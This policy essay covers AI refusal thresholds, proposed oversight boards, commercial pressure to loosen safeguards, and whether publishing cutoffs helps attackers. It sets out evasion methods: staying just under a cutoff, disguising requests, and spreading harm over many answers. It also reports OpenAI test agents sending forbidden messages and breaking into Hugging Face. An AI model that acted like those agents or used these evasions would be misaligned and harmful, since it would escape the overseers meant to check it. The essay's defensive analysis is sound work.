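A custodian board also could not hear an appeal from every chemist whom a chatbot wrongly refused. Users sent Meta's Oversight Board nearly 1.3 million appeals in 2022, and it issued about a dozen full decisions. A custodian board could pick cases that show a flaw in the cutoff and order a change for everyone, which Meta's board has no power to do.

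### Independent challenge inside the company

A board that meets once a month depends on employees who are willing to object. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that people lose control of AI by delegating it, one step at a time, until nobody in the organisation is able to refuse. They define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while that still helps, with consequences for anyone who fails to act. At most AI laboratories, they write, outsiders can warn or publish but can't stop anything.

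The proposed remedy starts with a written record of every consequential decision, made before anyone acts on it. The record names who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. The objector's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going through. An outside supervisor reads the whole record, while the public gets a summary that omits the objector's name so that a junior employee can object safely. The name of anyone who overrode a warning is public.

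Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each company to show that its power to stop has worked, either in practice or in a test that outsiders observed. If a company has not stopped anything yet, they would rather it admit that than describe a process. OpenAI's committee meets at least part of the requirement, because it has delayed models.

They recommend that companies first publish who holds which power, and leave contracts and laws for later. Their evidence is a review of fifty older mechanisms, such as referees and trading halts, which found that almost all began as one rule adopted by one party. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since we know about referees and trading halts because they lasted, while many other small voluntary rules have presumably disappeared. Publication takes little effort and is worth doing immediately, but a developer that has only published its procedure can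 still loosen the cutoff at any time.

The record would suit cutoffs well if it also named whoever approved a stricter cutoff. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a badly designed review can produce a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sick. Similarly, an official could avoid blame by setting a cutoff so strict that the system refuses biologists' questions.

### Designing a board for a cutoff

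A board with full control would set the threshold. Because the threshold's effect depends on the definition of harm and the classifier, the board would have to control those too, and it would soon be doing the developer's engineering. A veto over loosening is more practical, since the developer could still tighten the system within minutes. But every tightening would then be permanent unless the board agreed to undo it, so a temporary block should expire after, say, 60 days unless the board confirms it.

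The veto has to cover new classifiers and updates to the underlying model as well as the cutoff. The board could keep a collection of harmful requests and test the system on it after every change. If the system answers noticeably more of them than before, the change counts as a loosening, however the developer describes it. The collection has to stay secret, even from the developer's engineers, who could otherwise train the classifier to pass the test.

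For the same reason, the board needs its own technical staff and direct access to samples of blocked and answered requests, not just a summary from the developer. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators could supply much of the evidence, and the board, unlike them, would have the power to act on it.

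The board's money should come from a fee fixed several years in advance, ideally from several developers. A percentage of revenue would be a mistake, because the board would earn more whenever the systems answered more. Members should serve a single long term. Anthropic's trustees serve renewable one-year terms, which give them a chance each year to drop a difficult colleague. Different bodies should appoint the members, such as a national science academy, a patients' organisation and a legislature. Only an outside panel should be able to remove a member, and only for misconduct.

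An emergency can also be a reason to loosen a cutoff. In an outbreak, a strict biology cutoff may delay people working on a vaccine. Three board members together could grant vetted laboratories a looser cutoff for a week, after which the full board would have to confirm it. Loosening the public's cutoff would still require the ordinary procedure.

Users should appeal to the developer first, and the board should take cases that reveal a pattern. Whenever a developer asks for a looser cutoff, the board should appoint an advocate to argue for potential victims. It should publish the reasons for each decision and any dissent, but put details that could help an attacker in a sealed annex.

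### A request to loosen a biology cutoff

Suppose a developer blocks every biology request that its classifier scores at 0.30 or above, and asks the board to raise the cutoff to 0.50. About 200,000 requests a month score between the two cutoffs. The board's published value judgement is that it will accept up to 2,000 false refusals to prevent one missed harm. By the rule p > B / (B + H), the system should refuse any group of requests in which more than about 1 in 2,000 is harmful.

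On the first day, the developer submits the proposal, its error rates, any objections from its own staff and the name of the executive responsible. The board's staff check the file and draw 2,000 requests at random from the affected range. Biologists who don't work for the developer label the requests without seeing the scores or the users' names.

They find two harmful requests, or 1 in 1,000. That suggests about 200 a month in the whole range, though with so few cases the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 720. The best estimate is twice the level at which the system should refuse, so the board can't grant the request as it stands.

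Both harmful requests concerned growing viruses. None of the 1,200 requests about routine drug design was harmful, so the developer asks whether it can at least unblock those. The board can't tell yet, because when a sample of n requests contains no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence), or 1 in 400 here. The staff also singled out this group after seeing the results, which makes it more likely that the lack of harmful requests is due to chance. They therefore draw a fresh sample of 9,000 drug-design requests. The biologists again find nothing harmful, and the limit falls to 1 in 3,000.

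| Requests scoring 0.30 to 0.50 | Sample | Harmful | Rate the board uses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All biology | 2,000 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 (best estimate) | Keep blocking |
| Drug design only, first sample | 1,200 | 0 | 1 in 400 (upper limit) | Get more evidence |
| Drug design only, fresh sample | 9,000 | 0 | 1 in 3,000 (upper limit) | Allow, if outside testing agrees |

The board can learn little from ordinary traffic about a determined attacker, who will look for whatever the board has just unblocked. Outside testers therefore try to disguise dangerous requests as drug design. The advocate for potential victims argues that even a rate of 1 in 3,000 could mean 40 harmful answers a month, and asks how bad the worst of them would be. The board has to take this seriously, because its ratio of 2,000 is based on a typical missed harm, and one catastrophic answer could outweigh all the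 benefits. Suppose the testers fail to get anything seriously dangerous through, and the board votes five to two to approve.

The board publishes its decision on day 30. The system will answer drug-design requests that score up to 0.50, about 120,000 more requests a month, and will keep the old cutoff for the rest of biology. The published text includes the ratio of 2,000, the sample sizes, the possible 40 harmful answers, the responsible executive's name and the dissent. Permission lapses after six months unless the developer applies again with new data, and the board's staff can suspend it at once if they confirm a case of serious misuse.

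### Objections to a custodian board

Delay does harm even in this example, because during the 30 days the system refused about 120,000 drug-design requests, nearly all of them harmless. A board could reduce the harm by handling only a few dangerous subjects, such as pathogens and cyberattacks, and by giving researchers it has vetted a looser cutoff while it deliberates. The remaining delay is easier to justify for viruses than for drug design. It isn't justified for rude jokes, which the board should leave to the developer.

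Capture by the developer is harder to prevent. The developer will know the system better than the board members do and will meet with them often, and some members may hope to work there later. Long terms and a ban on later employment with the developer would help. Fear of blame may also make members too cautious. Publishing both kinds of error and letting wrongly refused researchers speak at hearings would make excessive caution easier to see.

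A board that a company creates may be independent and competent, but it has no democratic mandate from the people its decisions affect. A legislature could supply some of that authority by setting the overall level of acceptable risk and the rules for appointing members. The board would then apply that risk level to particular cutoffs. This arrangement fits the mixed panels favoured by the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed.

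The board's dependence on the developer's data is the most serious of these problems, because the developer may not know what is happening. In May 2026, OpenAI employees noticed that AI agents under test were exchanging messages they shouldn't have been able to send, but did not understand what this meant. In July, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible, and that it isn't publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier failures. Even with access to every company report, the committee would have learned too little if the people writing them had misread the signs.

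With its own staff and secret tests, a board would catch some of what a developer misses, but no board can examine everything. It can decide what happens when evidence is missing. If the developer can't show how often a group of requests is harmful, the board should reject a request to loosen the threshold for that group, as it did in the example until the second sample came in. But the same rule would let a developer keep an existing block by never measuring its false refusals, so the board should also be able to order that measurement and pay outsiders to do it.

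## Commercial pressure to loosen the threshold and how to detect it

In August 2026 and again in September, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic reduced the number of requests its Fable models block. Customers had complained about refusals before both changes. The changes may have been justified, because a cutoff can be needlessly strict and customers are often the first to notice. But a company under commercial pressure may also loosen a cutoff that should have stayed where it was, and its announcement could read the same as one for a real improvement.

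### Where the pressure comes from

Security professionals have particular reason to complain about false refusals, since studying an attack can look much like preparing one. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* described a surge of false refusals from an updated classifier in Opus 4.7, which preceded Fable 5. On 10 June, the day after Fable 5's launch, *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quoted a researcher who said the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post.

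In *The safety penalty*, published by late August for Cisco's threat-research group Talos, Bianco (2026) used the title phrase to describe the time defenders lose when a model refuses to analyse malicious code or explain a working exploit. His main example is Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's test agents broke into in July. When its staff tried to investigate, their usual cloud model refused the forensic request, and they lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). OpenAI had deliberately removed the guardrails from the model that caused the break-in, so the incident is a warning about lax safeguards as well as strict ones.

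Open-weight models make it easier for customers annoyed by refusals to leave. Bianco argues that these models have closed most of the gap in reasoning that used to justify putting up with refusals, and that attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse them. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready. This is sensible advice for each team, but it gives buyers data only on refusals, because they have no way to count the harmful answers that the same model gives other people. A developer that loosens its cutoff will therefore look better in a team's records even if those harmful answers increase.

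Benchmark scores have a similar bias. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, are the same model with different safeguards, so the difference between their scores shows how much the stricter safeguards lower performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic published both sets of scores in one table for the first time. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the gap, but a buyer who compares models by rank sees the lost points and no score for the attacks that the safeguards prevented.

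Investors can add to the pressure, although the evidence is mostly predictions. In June, just after Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested that analysts might consider the company slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit what the company earns from its best models. It also listed legal liability and lost trust among the possible consequences of a failure, so an investor who followed its advice would not simply want fewer refusals.

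EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth. Anthropic also warned that its directors' duties to the public may conflict with its financial interests and affect the value of its shares. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show how much money, if any, refusals have cost Anthropic.

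The prospectus also describes the risks of laxity. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned that misuse in biology could do even greater harm than AI-assisted cyberattacks. It added that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This should make shareholders cautious, but only up to a point, because they can lose no more than they invested. If a disaster cost more than the company was worth, the victims or the state would bear the rest.

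Anthropic had a commercial reason to worry that summer. Mowshowitz calculates that its revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, which he considered poor by its standards. He attributes the slowdown to models weaker than its rivals', Fable's data-retention rules and strong competition from OpenAI, and does not list refusals as a cause. He also thinks Anthropic used the prospectus to play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, that suggests the company believed investors did not want to hear about such sacrifices.

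### Developers that accepted a cost

Not every developer gave in to commercial pressure. To limit misuse, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro and accepted the resulting lower score on a hacking test. This makes particular sense for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can run it without the developer's guardrails.

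OpenAI was also preparing for a listing, though its preparations were less advanced than Anthropic's, and it became more cautious. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI planned to give only trusted testers the strongest of those abilities at first, and warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work. On the same day, Anthropic advertised fewer interruptions. The two companies were courting the same investors but moved in opposite directions, so the prospect of a listing does not determine where a developer sets its cutoff.

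EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also postponed the initial training of a new model for more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft. This is limited evidence about refusals, because preventing theft protects the developer's own most valuable asset, while a strict refusal cutoff mostly protects other people.

### The August 2026 biology update

Fable 5 launched in June with almost all biology blocked. On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its testing. Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the rules the classifier learns from, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and then retrained it. Users could expect far fewer fallbacks when they asked about symptoms, laboratory results or biology lessons, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

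Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. A company interested only in revenue would have been tempted to unblock pharmaceutical firms first, but Anthropic could also sell to those firms through trusted access, without loosening the public cutoff. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, it kept strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards on the public model and pointed researchers to its recently expanded verification programmes.

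Anthropic presented the August change as an improvement to the safeguards, while Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, called it a loosening. Both descriptions fit Anthropic's explanation that the classifier had become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones and that the boundary had also moved, opening more of the safety margin. A smaller margin lets more harmful requests through unless the classifier has improved enough to compensate.

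The 85 percent figure does not show whether the classifier had improved enough. The body of the announcement gives no rate of missed harm before or after the update. Anthropic reported only that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. "Generally" could describe a classifier that misses 1 percent of harmful requests or 10 percent. The difference matters because, by Anthropic's own assessment, Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that was unavailable elsewhere. The company also warned that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and some may now try to disguise them as health questions.

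The update came after two months of complaints and before the public prospectus, but this timing doesn't show whether commercial pressure caused it. Anthropic had promised in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), to reduce false refusals as quickly as it could, so it may have been carrying out that plan. The commercial motive was more explicit in September. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented the new model as a response to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. According to Axios, Anthropic promised 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users.

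### Telling a better classifier from a looser cutoff

A large fall in refusals is ambiguous, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful. At launch, the system blocks 5 percent of the harmless requests and misses 10 harmful ones. An update then cuts the share of harmless requests blocked by 85 percent, to 0.75 percent. The developer could have achieved this with a better classifier that still misses only 10 harmful requests, or by raising the old classifier's cutoff, which would make it miss 100.

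| Invented figures, per million requests | At launch | After a better classifier | After a looser cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 49,950 | About 7,490 | About 7,490 |
| Harmful requests answered | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| All requests blocked | 50,940 | About 8,480 | About 8,390 |
| Fall in all blocked requests | | 83.3 percent | 83.5 percent |

Neither users nor a manager who watched only the total number of blocked requests would notice a difference between the two updates. Yet the looser cutoff lets through ten times as many harmful requests as before. This is hard to detect in live traffic because the system doesn't flag the harmful requests it misses.

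To tell the updates apart, the developer needs a fixed set of test requests that experts have already labelled as harmful or harmless. It runs the old and new systems on this set and compares their rates of false refusals and missed harms. If false refusals fall and missed harms do not rise, the classifier has improved. If missed harms do rise, the developer has given up some protection, even if it has also improved the classifier.

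A real update may combine a better classifier with a looser cutoff, as Anthropic's explanation of the August change suggests. The developer can separate the two effects by finding the cutoff at which the new classifier misses as many harmful test requests as the old one did. In the invented example, the new classifier might block 2 percent of harmless requests at that cutoff. The fall from 5 to 2 percent would come from the better classifier, and the further fall to 0.75 percent from the looser cutoff. A reviewer could approve the first reduction without much debate and ask for reasons for the second.

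The test set needs enough harmful requests, including disguised ones. With 20, a classifier that misses 10 percent of harmful requests would have about a 12 percent chance of catching them all (0.9²⁰). With 100, that chance is below 1 in 30,000, but even 100 is too few to reliably distinguish a classifier that misses 1 percent from one that misses 2 percent.

Using the same requests every time also keeps changes in who uses the model from skewing the results. If biologists stopped using Fable 5 in June, it would have received fewer biology questions, and the number of fallbacks would have fallen even if the safeguards hadn't changed.

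The labels need the same care when the developer has rewritten its rules. In the example with the looser cutoff, the system misses 100 of 1,000 harmful requests. If the new rules reclassify 60 of those 100 as harmless, the developer can truthfully report 40 missed out of 940, or about 4 percent instead of 10. The new labels may well be right, since the old rules may have been too broad. But the developer should calculate the error rates under both the old and the new rules, so that a reviewer can see how much of the improvement came from changing the definition.

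A blocked request can also lead to a harmful answer if the fallback model writes one. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of the 5.1 models ran on the fallback model. The test should therefore count the answers that reach the user, whichever model wrote them.

### When a cutoff should move

A strict cutoff also harms people, such as the patient who can't get a laboratory result explained and the security team that loses an hour during an attack. Anthropic intended Fable 5's wide biology margin to be temporary. Once it had a more precise classifier, keeping the old margin would have blocked people for a reason that no longer applied.

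Loosening a threshold can be right even when it lets more harmful requests through. In the invented example, the looser cutoff lets the system answer about 42,460 more harmless requests and 90 more harmful ones, or about 470 fewer false refusals for each additional missed harm. Most people would probably accept that trade for requests to write insulting jokes. The custodian board in the earlier example would reject it for biology, because it would accept up to 2,000 false refusals to prevent one missed harm. A developer that makes such a trade should state and defend the ratio, instead of reporting only the fall in refusals.

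A developer can often find a narrower change than loosening the threshold for everyone. Many complaints come from people whose work the developer could verify, such as hospital staff and incident responders. A trusted-access programme that admits them within hours would have helped Hugging Face more than a slightly looser public cutoff, if the company had enrolled before the attack.

### Rules that make drift harder

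A threshold can drift a long way through small steps that each look reasonable. If ten successive updates each raise the number of missed harms by 20 percent, the total rises about sixfold (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). A developer that compares each version only with the previous one may never notice, so it should also compare every version with the first one it launched. Five further rules would make drift harder to miss or to excuse.

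The developer should write its criteria before launch, when nobody has complained and no particular customer is at stake. The criteria should set the highest acceptable rate of missed harm on the fixed test set and how many false refusals the developer will accept to prevent one missed harm. They should also specify what evidence would justify a looser cutoff. Otherwise, a manager who wants to keep an important customer can decide afterwards that the evidence is good enough.

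A company can still change criteria it has put in writing. Anthropic's earlier safety policy pledged to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless the company could be certain that it would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the pledge in February 2026 in favour of more flexible responses. One executive argued that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The pledge concerned model development, not refusals, but a company could use the same argument to loosen any cutoff stricter than its rivals'. Because the pledge was in writing, outsiders could at least see that Anthropic had abandoned it.

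A change log can help a later reviewer see whether, for example, several loosenings came shortly after large customers threatened to leave. Each entry should record the old and new settings, both error rates, the reason for the change, and the names of the people who requested and approved it. The log should cover changes to the classifier, its written rules, the fallback and any exemptions, as well as changes to the cutoff.

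The log will not include anything that nobody regarded as a change. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors did not screen strictly enough for the purpose. A log of the cutoff could have been complete and accurate without revealing the problem, because the cutoff had not moved. A developer therefore also needs to measure regularly what share of its traffic the classifiers screen.

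Loosening the threshold should require a second signature from someone outside the team that builds or sells the product, while one person should be able to tighten it in an emergency. The rule should apply whenever an update increases missed harms on the fixed test set, even if the engineers call it routine retraining. This safeguard is weaker than a custodian board's veto because the second signer works for the same company, and its chief executive can replace anyone who keeps refusing to sign. It also gives little protection if both signers trust a flawed test.

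The people who choose the cutoff should have no sales targets, and their bonuses should not depend on revenue, usage or a lower refusal rate. They still need to hear from customers, because complaints contain evidence of false refusals. Sales staff could pass on the blocked requests without the customer's name or the value of the contract. This separation can't remove every financial interest, because many employees own shares. It also doesn't protect the safety team from pressure from an executive who has promised investors faster growth.

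Each cutoff should have a review date, perhaps 90 days after launch, by which someone has to justify it again with new data. This keeps a hurried launch setting from becoming permanent, which protects both users from needless refusals and the public from missed harms. But a busy reviewer may simply renew the old setting, and managers can schedule the review for the week before a product launch, when the pressure to loosen is greatest. A fixed date can also come too late. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than four weeks after the August biology update, so every new model should also trigger a review.

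## Whether a public cutoff helps attackers

A public cutoff is of little use to attackers without other information that developers can keep secret. This weakens the main security argument for keeping cutoffs secret, which is that attackers would know what score to stay under. For example, if a system is known to block biology requests scoring 0.30 or above, someone who wants help with a pathogen could try to word a request so that it scores 0.29.

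### What an attacker would need to know

To stay just under a cutoff, an attacker has to know the cutoff and predict the classifier's harm estimate for the request. A cutoff of 0.30 has meaning only on the classifier's own scale. Suppose the developer squares every score and changes the cutoff from 0.30 to 0.09. The system still blocks the same requests, because squaring doesn't change the order of positive numbers. Someone who saw only the cutoff would think the system had become much stricter, and still wouldn't know which requests get through.

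An attacker could guess the scores, but near the cutoff even a small error can get an attempt blocked. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the attacker aims for a score of 0.25. The guardrail would still block about 37 percent of the attempts, and each block gives the developer a reason to look at the account.

An attacker would learn more from alpha, the cutoff in the Scientist AI design, because it limits the factor by which an answer may multiply the odds of harm. A chemist or another AI model could roughly estimate that factor without access to the guardrail. So a cutoff that the public can understand is also somewhat more useful to an attacker, but only if the attacker's estimates are close to the guardrail's.

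An attacker who gets barely under a cutoff may gain little if the developer has left a safety margin, because the answer was probably harmless anyway. This is usually what Anthropic calls a minor bypass, which unlocks only requests inside the margin. It distinguishes these from narrow harmful bypasses, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them.

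The more dangerous attacker disguises a harmful request so well that the classifier gives it a very low score, so it gets through whether the cutoff is 0.30 or 0.25. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards even though its cutoff was secret.

### Five disclosures, from least to most dangerous

Arguments about "publishing the threshold" often run together several kinds of information that differ greatly in their value to an attacker.

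| What the developer discloses | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|
| That a cutoff exists | Almost nothing, since the first refusal shows it |
| The category rules | A list of forbidden subjects, most of them obvious |
| The number | Little, unless the attacker can also predict scores |
| The score for each request | A measure of how close each request came to the cutoff |
| The classifier itself | Unlimited private testing that the developer can't observe |

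Anthropic has made the first two disclosures for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and has published a diagram of the safety margin with no numbers on it. The category rules could help an attacker slightly, for example by showing that the system treats one kind of security test more leniently than another. They help honest users more, because a programmer who knows the rules can tell whether a refusal was a mistake.

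The biggest increase in danger comes from going beyond publishing the cutoff to also revealing the score each request receives. Attackers can learn roughly where the cutoff lies from refusals, so keeping it secret slows them down and makes them do more work but gives no lasting protection. The delay is still useful to a developer that uses it to improve its safeguards. Revealing a score for every request would remove much of that delay and extra work.

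Disclosing both a cutoff and the scores it applies to can also be more dangerous than disclosing either alone. A website that filters comments with OpenAI's free moderation model and publishes its cutoffs discloses both, because any developer can get scores from the same model. This is reasonable when filtering insults but would be a bad choice when filtering information about pathogens.

Releasing the classifier is the most dangerous disclosure because attackers can then test it on their own computers, where the developer can't record failed attempts or close an account. Some companies, including Meta with Llama Guard, let anyone download their guard models, which helps small developers who could not build their own. A developer that uses such a model for a dangerous subject should assume that attackers have a copy, and add a check that isn't public.

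### Harm that builds up below the cutoff

A cutoff applied to each answer separately can miss harm that builds up over many answers, even if the cutoff is secret. Suppose alpha is 0.69, so the guardrail withholds any answer that would at least double the odds of harm. A user gets twenty answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.5. Each one passes because it multiplies the odds by only about 1.65. If the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A probability of harm of 1 in a million would then rise to about 2.2 percent.

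This can happen even if the user doesn't know the cutoff and intends no harm. The total danger also isn't always the sum of the separate estimates. Twenty answers that repeat the same fact may be hardly more dangerous than one, while other answers may be harmless separately and dangerous together.

A guardrail that remembers the conversation solves only part of the problem. Bengio and colleagues allow the harm estimate to take past queries into account, so the guardrail can detect when the next answer would complete a set of pieces that are dangerous only in combination. But the alpha rule compares answering with abstaining now, so the answers already released are part of the baseline. Before the twentieth answer, the probability of harm has already reached about 1.3 percent. The answer would raise it to 2.2 percent, which is again a rise of 0.5, so it passes.

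With the same memory and an absolute cutoff of 1 in 1,000, the guardrail would stop the fourteenth answer. It would then also stop harmless answers in the same conversation.

A system-level limit applies to the total rise in risk from a fixed starting point. Bengio and colleagues say that anyone who deploys the system must show how the rise from each answer relates to that total. Once this is known, the operator can divide the limit among the answers, either by giving each one a fixed share or by keeping a running total of the risk so far. Bengio and colleagues leave the details to future work.

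Suppose the limit is 2.3, a tenfold increase in the odds, and the rises add up. If the operator divides the limit equally among twenty answers, each may add only 0.115, and the system withholds every answer in the example. With a running account, it releases four answers, for a total of 2.0, and withholds the fifth. Equal shares are impractical for a public chatbot that gives a billion answers a week, because each answer could add only about two billionths, far below what any estimator could measure. With a single running account for all users, a few people could use up the whole limit and leave everyone else with refusals.

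Account-level monitoring is a more practical compromise. The developer adds up the estimated risk of the answers each account has received, and slows, reviews or blocks the account when the total gets too high. Publishing this limit would be less of a problem than publishing a cutoff for single answers, because someone who stays just below it still gets no more than the total estimated risk the developer decided to allow one account.

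That protection depends on linking accounts that belong to the same person or group, and on keeping records long enough to notice slow accumulation. Both reduce users' privacy. Monitoring can also penalise legitimate specialists. A hospital toxicologist may ask twenty worrying questions in a morning, and would need a higher allowance through trusted access. A limit for each account also does not cap the total for the whole system, because millions of accounts could each use a small part of their allowance.

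### Public thresholds for cash, DNA and photographs

Governments and companies have published thresholds in other fields where some people have strong reasons to stay below them. The danger of publishing a threshold depends mainly on whether people can see their own score and whether they can split their activity into smaller pieces.

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The amount of cash serves as the score, so depositors know it exactly and can easily split a deposit to stay under the threshold. The rule is still useful, which suggests that knowing a threshold is not enough to defeat it.

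The rule still works with a public cutoff partly because banks add smaller transactions together. According to eCFR's *Aggregation*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the manual for US bank examiners, adds that the total covers all of a bank's domestic branches and that managers must have systems to calculate it. Deposits made over a weekend count towards the next business day.

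Congress also made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten if the person does it while breaking another US law or as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The offence depends on the purpose, so a shop that deposits $9,000 a day because that is what it earns does nothing wrong. Banks also file confidential reports on suspicious behaviour, even below the public $10,000 threshold, and may not tell the customer.

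The backup measures have hurt innocent people. US tax officials seized money from small businesses that had earned it legally but kept their deposits below the reporting threshold, until Congress restricted the practice in 2019. Account-level monitoring of AI users could lead to similar mistakes, because a researcher who has learned to word questions so that they get answered may look just like someone probing the safeguards.

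People can at least dispute a cutoff that is public. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the US Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds that take into account how long a bank has known a customer, to reduce the burden on community banks. Basing thresholds on that history would resemble trusted access to AI systems.

Companies that make DNA to order compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms, and screening rules set the shortest stretch they must check. A 2024 US government framework set this threshold at 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA) and scheduled a reduction to 50 for October 2026, but an executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework. Customers know how long their orders are, and laboratories routinely join short pieces into longer ones, so publishing the threshold does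 give attackers some useful information.

The length could hardly have been kept secret, because many companies had to apply the same rule. Policymakers instead tried to make the threshold stricter and to have suppliers consider a customer's orders together. But short stretches of DNA are more likely to match harmless organisms by chance, so a shorter length produces more false alarms, just as a lower refusal cutoff does.

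Apple's threshold most closely resembles a cumulative limit on an AI account. In August 2021, Apple announced a system to detect known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage, and said publicly that it would review an account only after about 30 matches. Apple assumed its software might wrongly match one photo in a million, and chose 30 to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion.

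Under Apple's design, users could not see how many of their photos had matched, because the phone had no access to the result. Uploading photos one at a time would not have helped either, since the count covered the whole account. Publishing the cutoff did reveal that a few matches would not trigger a review, which was a real drawback, but it also let people judge how likely a false accusation was.

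The matching software proved a greater weakness than the threshold. Within two weeks of the announcement, outside programmers had extracted a version of the software from Apple's devices and produced a harmless image that it confused with another. Apple had anticipated this by including a second, secret matching check on its servers. The company dropped the plan in 2022 after criticism that focused on privacy and surveillance, so nobody knows how offenders would have responded to the threshold.

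| Threshold | Can people see their own score? | Can they split their activity? | What limits splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 in cash | Yes, exactly | Yes | Daily totals, a separate crime and confidential reports |
| Length of DNA | Yes for the length, not for the result of the check | Partly | A shorter length and review of a customer's orders together |
| Apple's 30 matches | No | Not within an account | A count that covers the whole account |
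| AI cutoff for one answer | Not unless the developer shows it | Yes | Account-level monitoring or a system-level limit |

An AI user knows less about the score than a bank customer does, but can split activity just as easily. In all three other cases, the designers dealt with splitting by adding up the pieces rather than hiding the cutoff.

### What theory says about secrecy

Cryptographers settled a similar question long ago. In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained everything except the key. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should not depend on hiding a system's design, though they need not publish it.

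A cutoff would work poorly as a cryptographic key. A cutoff between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has about a hundred possible values, while a modern key has too many for anyone to try them all. The owner of a key can also replace it without changing anything else, whereas changing a cutoff changes which harmless questions the system refuses. A developer should therefore design its safeguards as if attackers knew the number. This principle is harder to apply to the classifier, which has no small secret part that would keep it secure if everything else were public.

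Computer scientists have studied the problem more directly under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game. The first player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The second player, who knows the rule, can change a person's details before the decision, but incurs a penalty for each change. The first player wants the decisions to be correct for people's original details.

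Suppose a bank scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 and wants to lend only to those above 60. In the model, an applicant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2. If it costs 0.1 to raise a score by one point, nobody will pay for 20 points or more, so the bank can publish a cutoff of 80. An applicant at 65 pays for 15 points and gets the loan, while one at 55 would need 25 points and gives up. The bank accepts exactly the people it wants, even though everyone knows the rule. But qualified applicants between 60 and 80 have to spend money to look better.

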